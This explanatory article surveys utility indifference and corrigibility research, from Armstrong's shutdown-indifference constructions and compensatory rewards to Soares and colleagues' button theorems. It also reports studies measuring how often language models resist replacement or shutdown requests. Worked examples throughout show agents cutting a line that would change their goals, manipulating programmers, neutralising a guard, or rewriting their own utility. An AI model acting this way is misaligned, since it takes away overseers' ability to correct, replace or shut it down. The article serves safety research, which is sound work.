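# Utility indifference: keeping an agent indifferent to future changes in its reward function

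## Why an agent would resist or seek a change of its reward function

Utility indifference is a family of methods for designing artificial agents that gain nothing, by their own measure of success, from preventing or causing a change in that measure. In the standard example, designers want a machine that works at its task, stops when someone presses an off-switch, and doesn't try to influence whether the switch is pressed. According to *Utility indifference*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made the first proposal of this kind. The usual tool is a compensatory reward, which is given at the moment of change to make up for what the agent loses by it. The problem these methods address arises even for ordinary agents, and explaining it requires only a few concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning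 in which a system learns from numerical rewards.

### Rewards, policies and values

A reward function, R, is a rule that gives the agent a number for what happens at each step. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does after each history of observations and actions. The value of a policy, V, is the total reward the agent expects from a given point on if it follows that policy, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, then

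V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the expected amount. A policy has a value only relative to some reward function, which is why *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines value "with respect to R". One and the same policy can do well by R and badly by another function, R′. Older papers speak of utility functions instead, which give a number to a whole course of events. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, take that number to be a discounted sum of amounts earned step by step, and on that assumption the two vocabularies translate into each other.

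Suppose a sorting machine can handle one parcel per step. Its reward function R gives 1 for a blue parcel and 0 for a red one, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Under R, sorting blue parcels forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The programmers plan to replace R with R′ from the next step on, and R′ gives 1 for red and 0 for blue. The machine can sort a blue parcel now and let the change happen, or spend this step cutting the line that would carry the change.

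| | Value by R | Value by R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sort now, let the change happen | 1 | 9 |
| Cut the line, then sort blue for ever | 9 | 0 |

The machine chooses now, while it is still maximising R, so it compares 1 with 9 and cuts the line. The 9 in the right-hand column doesn't affect the choice, although the machine would receive it in full after the change. The machine need not fear being altered or wish to survive to choose this way. The choice does depend on the discount factor γ. At 0.5 both options are worth 1 by R, and with a lower γ the machine would leave the line uncut.

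### Judging the future by the present function

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent that maximises U has a reason to stop its programmers from switching it to U\*, because the switch rates poorly by U. Learning that the programmers meant U\* all along does not remove this reason, because it does not change U. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that nearly any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. Bill Hibbard gave an early formal version of the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), proving that a certain kind of agent will not choose to modify its utility function or its discounting.

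Everitt and colleagues compared three ways of computing value for an agent that can rewrite itself, and only one of them yields Omohundro's conclusion that the agent will protect its utility function. Their "realistic" agent scores the future by its present utility function and foresees that a changed function would change its later behaviour. It therefore makes only harmless modifications to itself, and it also resists its designers' corrections. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step by whichever function it will have by then, so its best option is to install a function that gives everything the maximum score. In their example, a hedonistic chess program finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 permanently. A realistic chess program would not use the bug, because a successor that gets maximum utility for any move would win fewer games, which is what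 the program's present function measures. The "ignorant" agent uses its present function but predicts the future as if its policy could not change. This mistaken prediction makes it indifferent to modifying itself, and it may damage itself by accident.

The same change can attract one agent and repel another. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) shows both tendencies in a small grid world, where neither agent does the intended task. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the reward function they installed rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Visiting the user's square corrects the error, and other squares let the agent flip the settings itself. A standard reinforcement learner, which maximises whatever reward it will actually receive, changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds are both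 rewarded, then collects both. An agent that plans by its current reward function and foresees the effects of a change avoids the user and the settings and keeps gathering rocks.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that when an agent has many goals, self-preservation may serve one of them without serving the whole set, which might include respect for human preferences. The objection is sound against loose versions of the argument. In the sorting example, though, R is everything the machine maximises, so whether it resists a change depends on the value of R with and without that change. A machine whose reward function gave enough weight to the programmers' wishes would not cut the line. But programmers most want to change a reward function when they have got it wrong, and one of their mistakes may be in the part about their own wishes.

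Two quick remedies fail. The first is to write a shutdown routine into the agent's code and leave its goals unchanged. According to Arbital, an agent that could edit its code and work out how the routine affects its goals would remove the routine. The second is to penalize the agent for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues argue that this gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing the programmers that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They would rather not build a system that runs such a search, even if they expected the search to fail.

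### A second function for the button

The obvious repair is to put the button into the goals themselves. Score the agent by one function if nobody presses the button, and by a second function, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. The agent then has a reason of its own to shut down after a press. Soares and colleagues examined this construction and asked five things of the combined utility function U:

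1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down once someone has pressed the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. U gives it a reason to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises the normal utility function.

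In the model, the agent first takes an action, a. The programmers then either press the button or leave it, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, and some of its options count as shutting down. The normal function Uₙ is the programmers' first attempt at stating their goals and may contain errors. The shutdown function Uₛ assigns a fixed utility c to shutting down and a lower utility to anything else. U equals Uₙ if the button is not pressed and Uₛ if it is.

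An agent that observes a press will therefore shut down and collect c. Write v(a) for what Uₙ yields when the agent begins with a and no press comes. The expected utility of beginning with a is then

E(a) = P(no press | a) · v(a) + P(press | a) · c

Uₛ alone leads to the same behaviour whatever the size of c, as long as shutting down gives more utility than the alternatives. Adding a constant to a utility function never changes what an agent does. But when the two functions are combined in one formula, c affects how the agent weighs one outcome of the button against the other, and the programmers have to choose its value.

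Theorem 1 covers a price that is too low. Take a default action a\* and a manipulative action a⁻, say deceiving the programmers or physically obstructing the button. By Uₙ the manipulation is worse by some cost χ, so v(a⁻) = v(a\*) − χ, but it raises the probability of no press by δ. Subtracting one expected utility from the other gives

E(a⁻) − E(a\*) = δ · (v(a⁻) − c) − P(no press | a\*) · χ

The first term is the extra chance of the normal payoff in place of c. The second is the expected cost of the manipulation. The difference is positive, and the agent manipulates, whenever c lies below the threshold

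ζ = v(a⁻) − P(no press | a\*) · χ/δ

Suppose the default has a normal utility of 10 and the manipulation 9, and the manipulation cuts the probability of a button press from 0.5 to 0.1. Then δ is 0.4 and ζ is 7.75. If shutdown has a utility of 0, the expected utility is 5 for the default and 8.1 for the manipulation, so the agent gives up one unit of normal utility to make a press less likely. Soares and colleagues add that not every action of this form is sinister, since an agent might spend effort on making a new sub-agent safe, which would reassure its programmers. The theorem requires only one bad action of this form.

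Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed. Let a⁺ also cost 1 unit but raise the chance of a press from a half to nine tenths. The agent then prefers a⁺ whenever c exceeds 10.25. At c = 20, for instance, a⁺ is worth 18.9 and the default 15. Soares and colleagues consider this error potentially very dangerous, even though the agent ends up switched off, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm to persuade the programmers to press it.

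When c is between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent gains nothing from either manipulation, but only because manipulating loses it some utility, χ. If χ were zero, both thresholds would be 10, and any error in c would give the agent a reason to interfere. More capable agents will presumably find ways to interfere that reduce χ. In the toy model, Soares and colleagues can avoid this problem by setting c to the most that Uₙ could yield without a press, which is 10. Outside the toy model, according to Arbital, the designers cannot foresee the best policies open to the agent, so they cannot calibrate the two utility scales against each other in advance. This suggests compensating the agent by an amount that tracks its changing estimates, although an agent with nothing at stake in the button may also have no reason to keep it working.

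The difficulty does not depend on the details of this model. Thorstad restates a theorem Elliott Thornley published in 2024 about preferences over uncertain outcomes, which assumes no particular utility function. If an agent can influence the button and prefers some outcome it predicts without a press to some outcome it predicts with one, it will reliably choose to prevent the press, or to cause it if the preference is reversed. The theorem requires six conditions, most of which are familiar requirements of consistency, such as transitive preferences and planning by backward induction. The most contestable one here is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad observes that some natural replies involve denying this condition. A designer could try to build an agent that minds tampering for its own sake. The theorem would then not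 apply, but the designer would have to say what counts as tampering, which is close to the difficulty with penalties.

### How often current models resist

These results are about idealised maximisers. Several groups have measured what deployed language models do when someone proposes to replace them or tells them to stop.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 generated decisions about a software upgrade. Each model judged each case twice with the same benchmark scores, once as the system in service and once as its proposed replacement. The replacement was always the better system on average. The researchers counted how often a model advised against the upgrade as the current system but recommended it as the replacement. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version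 of Grok 4, and it exceeded 40% for 13 models.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different question and found much lower figures. It inserted requests to stop into records of software work and noted whether the model complied, in 63,000 tests covering seven models and six wordings of the request. Models could check a signature to confirm that the request was genuine. Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified (programming problems), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on recorded sessions of developers at work. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. In separate runs of the same tasks without the signature check, Qwen's rate was 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23.0%. Some apparent resistance may therefore be doubt about who sent the request.

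Both studies measure behaviour, and neither shows that a model maximises a fixed reward. Their results also fit the theorems only loosely. An agent that cared only about the task would welcome a successor that does the same task better, so the argument about goal preservation does not predict the reversals that Migliarini and colleagues found. They write that their rate does not capture "underlying motivations". The tests by Biyani and colleagues come closer, since stopping means leaving work unfinished, but they begin after the request to stop has arrived and leave out attempts to prevent it, which are the subject of Theorem 1. Between 12% and 26% of the refusals, depending on the dataset, came with the explanation that the task takes priority. A maximiser of task reward might give that explanation, but so might a model that is merely following its earlier instructions.

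Low rates are just as hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the steadiest model in the main test by Migliarini and colleagues. When they compared real products by their published scores, it accepted replacement by nearly every challenger, including challengers with weaker reported results, in at least half of the trials.

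## Making an agent indifferent to a single event

Armstrong originally proposed deriving the utility of shutdown from the agent's own expectations, so that the designers need not set it in advance. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a guard in another room with a finger on a detonator. The detonator alone gives little protection, because a capable AI that meant to betray its makers would first take control of the explosives or the guard. If the AI valued an explosion as much as a successful betrayal, it would have no reason to do this. To set the two values equal by hand, the designers would have to know how much the AI valued betrayal, and if they knew that, they could simply give betrayal no value.

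### Grouping worlds by their history

The construction concerns one event, X, which happens with probability p at a definite moment. A world is a complete course of events, and u is the agent's utility function. For any set S of worlds, U(S) is the average utility of its members, weighted by their probabilities. This is the utility the agent would expect if it knew only that the actual world was in S. The adjusted utility function comes from u as follows.

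1. Put two worlds into the same group if their histories are identical up to the moment of X. Call the group E (a set here, and not the sign for an expected amount). Split it into E₁, the worlds where X happens, and E₀, the worlds where it does not.
2. Leave the utility of every world in E₀ as it was. Do the same for worlds in which the moment never comes, for instance because nobody presses the button that would set off the process.
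3. Add −U(E₁) + U(E₀) to the utility of every world in E₁.

Both halves of the group now have the same expected utility. The worlds in E₀ have not changed, so their average is still U(E₀). Every world in E₁ has moved by the same amount, so the average of E₁ has moved by that amount too, and it becomes

U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀)

In a group of four worlds, the sorting machine has worked normally until now. The worlds differ in whether the machine is then shut down, which is the event X, and in how many parcels arrive afterwards. Either many or few arrive, with equal probability. Utility is the number of parcels sorted. If the machine is shut down, the staff sort a few by hand.

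| World | Utility by u | Adjusted utility |
|---|---|---|
| No shutdown, many parcels | 12 | 12 |
| No shutdown, few parcels | 4 | 4 |
| Shutdown, many parcels | 3 | 9 |
| Shutdown, few parcels | 1 | 7 |

Here U(E₀) is 8 and U(E₁) is 2, so each shutdown world gains 6 and the shutdown worlds also average 8. The whole group is worth p · 8 + (1 − p) · 8 = 8, whatever p is. The two shutdown worlds still differ by 2, so if the machine had any choice left to make after X, it would choose as before.

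The balance also holds whatever the agent learns before X. All the worlds in a group share the same history up to X, including everything the agent has observed, so an observation rules out either the whole group or none of it. Armstrong (2010) concludes that the agent's decisions before X are the same for every value of p.

As Armstrong recounts in *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, his first attempt put all worlds with X into one set and all worlds without X into another, without grouping them by history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information could break the indifference. In the discussion under the post, Armstrong gave the example of an AI that may or may not have a backup copy. With a backup, its utility is 2 whether or not the explosives destroy it. Without one, its utility is 2 if it survives and 0 if it does not. If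 the four worlds are equally likely, the worlds without an explosion average 2 and those with an explosion average 1, so the first method adds 1 to both explosion worlds, raising them to 3 with a backup and 1 without. If the AI then discovers that it has no backup, it compares 2 with 1 and prefers to survive. Grouping by history instead adds 0 to the explosion world with a backup and 2 to the one without, so all four worlds have a utility of 2.

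An agent that cannot yet tell which of two groups it is in may treat them as one, provided it refines the calculation when it learns more. Because X has the same probability in every group, the finer shifts (0 and 2 here) average out to the coarse one (1), so the refinement does not change what the agent already calculated for the two groups together. Armstrong suggested that human overseers might use this as a check. They could take a cruder version of the utility function that they do understand, pick any set of histories they can distinguish, and test whether its two halves come out equal.

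### A chance process on the wire

Armstrong's post gives probabilities for the guard example. An AI that tries to seize power can neutralise the guard first, with a 2% risk that the plan fails, or leave the guard alone, with a 1% risk because the simpler plan has fewer ways to go wrong. Under its original utility function, the AI neutralises the guard, because leaving the guard alone almost certainly ends in an explosion. If the AI instead values an explosion as much as control, leaving the guard alone has a 99% chance of an outcome it rates as success, compared with 98% for neutralising the guard. The AI therefore leaves the guard alone, and the guard can press the button.

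The button must not fire the explosives directly, however. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a button that sends a shutdown signal along a wire. A chance process on the wire either lets the signal through, which is the event X, or blocks it. The designers make blocking extremely unlikely, so in practice the button works. But the agent's decisions do not depend on how likely blocking is, and it behaves as it would if the process blocked nearly every signal. The agent therefore loses only as much from a press as it would from a failed press. The same chance process can be applied to a signal that replaces the agent's goal instead of shutting the agent down, as in the later note *Indifference utility functions*.

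The advantage is that the designers only have to specify one physical process on a wire, which is much easier than specifying "shutdown" or "defection". The adjustment also works on any utility function, however complicated. People had previously suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. Armstrong objects that this belief is hard to express in basic terms, and that planting a false belief in a very capable system could have unpredictable effects.

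Readers of the post replied that anyone able to inspect and edit the AI's utility function could check whether it ranked good outcomes above bad ones. Armstrong answered that knowing a function is different from knowing which outcomes it will lead to, and that the adjustment requires only knowing the function. He seems right in principle, but in practice the adjustment still needs a utility function that someone can locate and change, and somebody to sort worlds into groups. The 2010 report concedes that people are unlikely to manage the sorting and that leaving it to the AI could be dangerous.

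The designers build in a chance of failure because, in general, they need to calculate U(E₀), the expected utility given that the process blocks the signal. This is the sum of probability times utility over the worlds in E₀, divided by the total probability of E₀. If blocking were impossible, both numbers would be zero and the result would be undefined. A tiny probability is enough to avoid this, since the division cancels it out. In the story of the guard, which has only a few outcomes, the designers could instead leave out the chance of failure and set the utility of the explosion by hand.

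The same problem arises if the agent predicts the result. An agent that could predict a coin toss from the motion of the hand, for example, would know that one half of the group was impossible and would again divide by zero. Armstrong therefore recommends a quantum measurement or, failing that, a coin toss in a chaotic environment. A quantum measurement also keeps p constant.

Suppose an agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges for someone to shut it down if it loses. Grouping by history also keeps the adjustment from crediting that shutdown with the utility of a win. The draw comes before the signal reaches the chance process, so the agent has lost the lottery in both halves of the group, and the shutdown is worth only as much as losing and surviving. A reader who had raised this case as an objection under the post accepted this answer, which depends on the agent having no influence over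 the chance process.

Indifference to X does not make the agent indifferent to people. After a failed press, the alarmed guard may telephone the power station or try some other switch. Another commenter on the post expected the AI to keep appearing cooperative until it could survive every countermeasure, and thought that its indifference to one set of explosives would make little difference in the end. Armstrong allowed that the difference might be small, but suggested that the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give the humans time.

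Indifference also means that the threat of an explosion no longer gives the AI a reason to behave well. In the discussion of *Utility Indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, another LessWrong post, Armstrong proposed adding a second batch of explosives that the AI would not be indifferent to, kept as separate from the first as possible. The AI would have a strong reason to disarm the second batch, but the first would remain in place even if it did.

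### Copying from the matching world

Armstrong's 2015 paper gives a simpler way to reach indifference that doesn't require computing a conditional expectation. It describes every world by the values of a list of underlying physical variables, one of which records whether X happened. Each world with X has a twin that differs from it only in that variable. The adjusted function keeps the utility of each world without X and gives each world with X the utility of its twin.

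The variables must be chosen carefully. If the list included later facts, such as whether the machine is running, the twin of a shutdown world would be a world in which the process blocked the signal and the machine stopped anyway. Copying that twin's utility would not compensate the agent for the shutdown. The list must therefore contain only things that X does not affect, and the rest of each world has to follow from them. Armstrong had already asked in the earlier post how anyone could match a particular world in which the AI blew up with a particular one in which it took control. Averaging over groups avoids this problem, and the 2015 paper keeps that method as an alternative that may be easier in practice. The paper's version drops the reference to histories and requires that no evidence available before X can change the relative probabilities of the worlds within a group.

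Armstrong also applies the idea to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle might choose its answers for their effect on readers, and in the extreme case persuade them to release it. To prevent this, the designers can pass each answer through a process that has a tiny chance of erasing it, and set the utility of worlds where people read the answer equal to the utility of worlds where the process erased it. The oracle then chooses its answers as if nobody would ever see them. Its utility function must reward a good answer for its own sake, since any reward that depends on readers has no effect on its choice.

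The direction of the copying is essential, because equal utilities alone do not show that an agent is safe. If the designers replaced the utility of worlds where the answer is erased with the utility of worlds where it is read, the two would still be equal, but the oracle would choose its answers as if people always read them. A shutdown button with the same mistake would produce an agent that acts as if every shutdown succeeds.

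### Acting as if an event were impossible

Such an agent behaves as if it were certain that X will not happen. A commenter on Armstrong's 2010 post noticed that designers could get the same behaviour by changing the agent's beliefs, setting the probability of every world with X to zero and scaling up the others to total 1. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves a precise version of this equivalence and calls the behaviour effective disbelief.

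The proof applies only to events that the agent cannot influence. Let P(Z | h, π) be the probability of an event Z, given the history h so far and an agent that follows policy π from then on. Z is unriggable if, for every history h and any two policies π and π′,

P(Z | h, π) = P(Z | h, π′)

The agent can still learn about an unriggable event, just as someone who studies the clouds can forecast rain better without changing the chance of it. A quantum measurement is unriggable for any agent that cannot tamper with it, but a button press is usually riggable, because the agent can provoke the guard or tie him up.

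Now take an agent with reward function R, defined over whole histories, and change its reward to a constant c in every history where Z occurs. The value of a policy π after history h becomes

P(Z | h) · c + P(not Z | h) · V₀(π)

where V₀(π) is the reward by R that the agent would expect from π if it ruled Z out and scaled up the remaining probabilities. The two probabilities carry no π because Z is unriggable. The first term is therefore the same for every policy, and the second is V₀(π) times a positive constant, as long as Z is not already certain. Whichever policy maximises V₀ also maximises the whole expression, so the agent acts exactly like an R-maximiser that thinks Z impossible. This is Theorem 13 of the paper.

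Because the agent cannot make Z more or less likely, the constant c can be any number, unlike the utility of shutdown in the button model of Soares and colleagues. But once the agent knows that Z has occurred, every policy earns c, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Armstrong's shift avoids this drawback.

Effective disbelief can also make a small amount of human oversight more useful. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, a robot at a concert is meant to give wristbands to adults, and it later gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half of the people who arrive are adults, and judging by appearance is right two times in three. A human checks the identity papers of a random 1% of arrivals, corrects any mistake and reduces the robot's reward by 1 for each one. The robot can also ask for papers itself, which reduces its reward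 by 1. It gets the most reward by giving everyone a wristband, which yields 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 for judging by appearance.

If the reward is fixed at 0 whenever no human checks, the robot acts as if a human checked everybody. Only adults would end up with wristbands, and drinks would bring in 0.5 per person under any policy. Giving everyone a wristband would cost 0.5 in fines, leaving 0. Going by appearances would cost 1/3, leaving 1/6, and asking everyone for papers would lose 0.5 overall. The robot therefore goes by appearances, although the human still checks only one person in a hundred.

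Editing the agent's beliefs is simpler than adjusting its utility function, but Armstrong argued in the forum discussion that the two agents differ in what they know, even if they behave the same way. An oracle that gave zero probability to anyone reading its answers would observe an event it considered impossible each time someone read one. An AI with an edited prior might also work out that humans had tampered with it, and since it would still prefer some outcomes of X to others, it might try to change the prior back. An agent with an adjusted utility function can know the true probability of X and has no preference between its outcomes.

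More recent work aims to train agents to have a similar disregard. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, and proves that under further conditions such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It therefore also ignores how likely it is that someone will shut it down early.

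### The bets such an agent accepts

An agent that was sure a coin would land tails would bet on tails at any odds. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent with accurate beliefs would do the same if its reward were fixed whenever the coin landed heads, because losing the bet would not reduce its reward.

The agent with the button on a wire has the same weakness. Suppose the chance process blocks one signal in a million and the guard has just pressed the button. Before the signal arrives, somebody offers the agent a bet in which it gains 1 unit if the process blocks the signal and loses 1,000 if the signal gets through. Measured by u, the bet loses almost exactly 1,000 on average. But it raises U(E₀) by 1 and lowers U(E₁) by 1,000, so the shift −U(E₁) + U(E₀) grows by 1,001, and both halves of the group end up worth 1 more than before. The agent therefore accepts, and its owners bear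 the loss. It would accept even if the stake were a million, although it could state the true odds correctly.

Any plan that has good results if the agent keeps running but does damage if it stops halfway is a bet of the same form, even if no one offers the agent a wager. One commenter on the second LessWrong post predicted an "untidy shutdown", in which the AI might start flying an aircraft or operating a nuclear plant when it already knew that somebody was about to blow it up. Armstrong replied that this was still better than letting the AI take over. Another commenter concluded that nobody could let such an AI control an unstable reactor, because the button would become too dangerous to press.

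That reply is fair for a last resort against a hostile AI, but less convincing for a switch that people mean to use routinely. The designers also cannot fix the problem by adding a reward for leaving things tidy at shutdown. The agent would collect that reward only in worlds where X happens, so the shift would cancel it, just as it cancels the loss on the bet. They would have to reward something that does not depend on a shutdown, such as keeping the aircraft in a state where a human pilot could take over at any time.

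## One change of reward function: the compensatory reward

The signal on the wire can also replace the agent's goal instead of shutting the agent down. Armstrong studied this case in 2015 because an agent that learns its values from people already has some values, and these affect how it learns the rest. It may put off a question, word it to get the answer it prefers, or ask when the person answering is tired.

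His example is "Cake or Death", named after a comedy sketch. An agent gives equal probability to two views of what is right, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before acting it can ask its programmers which view is correct. It has already worked out that they will answer "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes, so it will bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still give the two views equal probability, so it will cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give something up to get the answer.

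Armstrong's first remedy is a condition on how the agent learns. Given any fact, the agent's actions must not change the probability it expects to assign to each view. An agent that met this condition and foresaw the answer "cake" would already value cake. But Armstrong could not say how to build such an agent, so he turned to a model he calls "rough and ready", in which the programmers replace the agent's utility function and compensate the agent for the difference.

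### Replacing one utility function with another

Let u be the present utility function and v the new one. As before, a chance process on the wire either lets the signal through (the event u→v) or, very rarely, blocks it, this time for good (the event u→u). When the signal gets through, the agent's utility function changes from u to

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The agent estimates both expectations at the moment of the change, and from then on they are fixed numbers.

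The term −E(v | u→v) cancels the value the agent expects to get as measured by v. Since v − E(v | u→v) has an expected value of zero, the agent doesn't gain by moving to an easy goal or lose by moving to a hard one. The term E(u | u→u) compensates the agent for giving up u with the value it would have expected, as measured by u, if the signal had failed. In "Cake or Death", u is the divided function, which is worth 1.5 to an agent that keeps it, and v counts only cakes and is worth 1. With the compensatory reward, an agent that asks gets 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, the same as it would have had without asking.

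Before the change, the v terms cancel in expectation, so the agent chooses the action a with the highest E(u | a, u→u), as if the signal were certain to fail. After the change, the two expectations are constants that don't affect its choices, so the agent maximises v. By Armstrong's Theorem 4.1, the agent is a pure u-maximiser before the change and a pure v-maximiser after it, and it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. If it could steer the programmers towards v or some third function w without reducing u, it would not care which they chose. Nor would it care whether v became easier or harder to satisfy.

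The theorem requires that the utility functions be bounded, or at least that the agent be unable to produce unlimited utility. Otherwise, the rule could subtract one infinite amount from another. The rule also covers only changes that arrive by the prescribed signal. The agent still resists all other changes, which Armstrong regards as desirable because a stranger might want to change its values too.

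*Indifference utility functions* writes the rule as a single function that rates whole courses of events, as a utility function is supposed to, rather than as one that changes partway through. This function equals v plus the compensation in every history where someone presses the button and the change goes through, and u in every other history.

### Theorem 17

Armstrong and O'Rourke restate the construction for reward functions and prove it more directly. Their agent acts for a fixed number of steps without discounting, and a reward function gives one number to the complete history. R applies up to step t and R′ after it. Let h be the history up to step t + 1, when the change has just taken place, and let π be the agent's own policy. V\*(R, h) is the highest reward by R that any policy could expect from h. V(R′, π, h) is the reward by R′ that the agent expects from the policy it will in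 fact follow. The compensatory reward, which the agent gets once, at step t + 1, is

C = V\*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h)

and the agent maximises the expected sum of R′ and C. Theorem 17 says that its actions up to and including step t are optimal for R, and that its later actions are optimal for R′.

The second half follows at once. After step t + 1 the agent has already received C, so only R′ is left to maximise.

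For the first half, take any history g that ends before the change. At that point the agent does not yet know what h will be, and it expects a total of

V(R′, π, g) + E[V\*(R, h) | g, π] − E[V(R′, π, h) | g, π]

The first term is what it now expects to get by R′. The last term is the average, over all the ways the remaining steps could turn out, of what it will expect to get by R′ when the change comes. These two amounts are equal, because the average of an agent's later forecasts is its present forecast, provided it uses the same probabilities throughout. They cancel, and what remains is

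E[V\*(R, h) | g, π]

This is the reward the agent would get, as measured by R, if it followed π until the change and the best policy for R from then on. It does not depend on R′. To maximize it, the agent must act optimally for R until the change, which is the first half of the theorem.

The proof depends on C subtracting the value of the agent's actual policy under R′. If C subtracted the best possible value instead, an agent that performed imperfectly under R′ would lose value from the change and have a reason to resist it. The other term, V\*(R, h), is a best possible value because the theorem is about perfect maximisers. An agent that would have earned less than V\*(R, h) under R gets too much compensation, so it has a reason to bring the change about. Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a more general definition, as does the forum post *Indifference and compensatory rewards*. It avoids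 this mismatch by comparing the policy the agent would have followed with the one it will follow, using the agent's own valuation of each. It also applies when the policy changes but the reward function does not.

The theorem assumes that the change takes place at step t, but the same compensatory reward C also removes the agent's reason to block the change. If the change goes ahead, the rest of the run is worth V(R′, π, h) + C, which is V\*(R, h). If somebody stops it, and the situation is otherwise the same, the agent keeps R and also expects V\*(R, h). Discounting doesn't affect the argument for a single change, because γ reduces C and the values it replaces by the same factor.

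### A robot that neither resists nor prepares

Consider a sorting robot with a discount factor of 0.9. It expects a reward of 1 per step under R and 0.4 per step under R′, which rewards finer sorting. With this discount factor, a steady reward of 1 is worth 10, so the values at the change are 10 under R and 4 under R′, and the compensatory reward C is 6. Unlike the sorting machine discussed earlier, which judged everything by R, this robot counts the rewards it will actually receive from whichever function is in force at the time. Without compensation, it would therefore give up as much as 6 in reward to prevent the change.

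Suppose the agent can give up 0.5 in reward to block the change. It can instead give up 0.5 to calibrate a scanner that it will need for the finer sorting, which would raise the value of R′ from 4 to 8. All amounts are as of the moment of the change.

| What the robot does | Cost | Value of what follows | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the change happen | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Blocks the change | 0.5 | 10 | none | 9.5 |
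| Prepares for R′ | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 9.5 |

With the compensation, blocking the change only wastes 0.5. Preparing for the change wastes the same amount, because every unit that the robot adds to the value of R′ is subtracted from its compensation. The compensation can also be negative. If R′ gave 2 per step, it would be worth 20, C would be −10, and the total would again be 10, so the robot would have no reason to try to bring about the change.

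The owners want the finer sorting from the change onwards, and would have given up 0.5 for an improvement worth 4. They may lose more than that because, as Armstrong points out, an indifferent agent will give up anything it may value in future for a tiny amount of extra value now. If the robot can earn another 0.1 by R by stripping the scanner for parts, the value of R′ falls to 0, C rises to 10, and the total is 10.1, so the robot strips the scanner. Armstrong describes this as a necessary consequence of indifference, not a design error, though he grants that it may be undesirable.

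His Lemma 4.4 also describes a loss as measured by the old function, u. An agent can raise the expected value of u by a if it acts now, or by b if it waits, but the change to v will come while it is waiting. It chooses whichever is larger. If it waits, it never does the work, because by then it is maximising v. Suppose the robot could clear a backlog today for a reward of 2, or next week, with a better conveyor, for 3, and the change is due tomorrow. The robot waits, its compensation includes the 3 it would have earned, and the backlog is not cleared. The robot can predict all of this correctly, but the prediction has no effect on its plans, so an agent of this kind might begin a ten-year project the evening before its goal changes.

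The designers could make R reward some preparation, for instance by giving the robot a reward of 1 if the scanner is calibrated at the time of the change. The robot would then calibrate the scanner, for a net gain of 0.5. But the designers would have to know, when they wrote R, what R′ would require. That is feasible for a planned change of task, but much less so when the change corrects a mistake that nobody had noticed.

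Designers sometimes want an agent not to prepare for a change in its reward function. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert example, the robot prepared for the second half of its job by giving everyone a wristband so that it could serve more drinks later. Suppose that one reward function applies while the robot hands out wristbands and counts only fines and requests for identity papers, and that another applies afterwards and counts drinks. With compensation at the change, the drinks no longer affect the robot's decision about wristbands. Giving everyone a wristband now means an expected fine of 1/200 per person, against 1/300 for going by appearances, so the robot goes by appearances. Later it serves anyone who has a wristband. The compensatory reward removes the motive for both useful and harmful preparation, since both work by raising the value of R′.

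### Whose estimate sets the payment

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the agent knows the true probabilities. They say that if its beliefs are wrong, every calculation must still use those beliefs, because the agent acts on what it expects. Suppose the robot expects 4 from R′, but its designers know it will really get 7. If they give it a compensatory reward of 10 − 7 = 3, the robot expects a total of 7 and will sacrifice up to 3 in reward to block the change. The designers have to give it 6, although they know this is too much. Small errors matter because an error of 0.1 per step becomes an error of 1 in the value at γ = 0.9, and a larger one as γ approaches 1.

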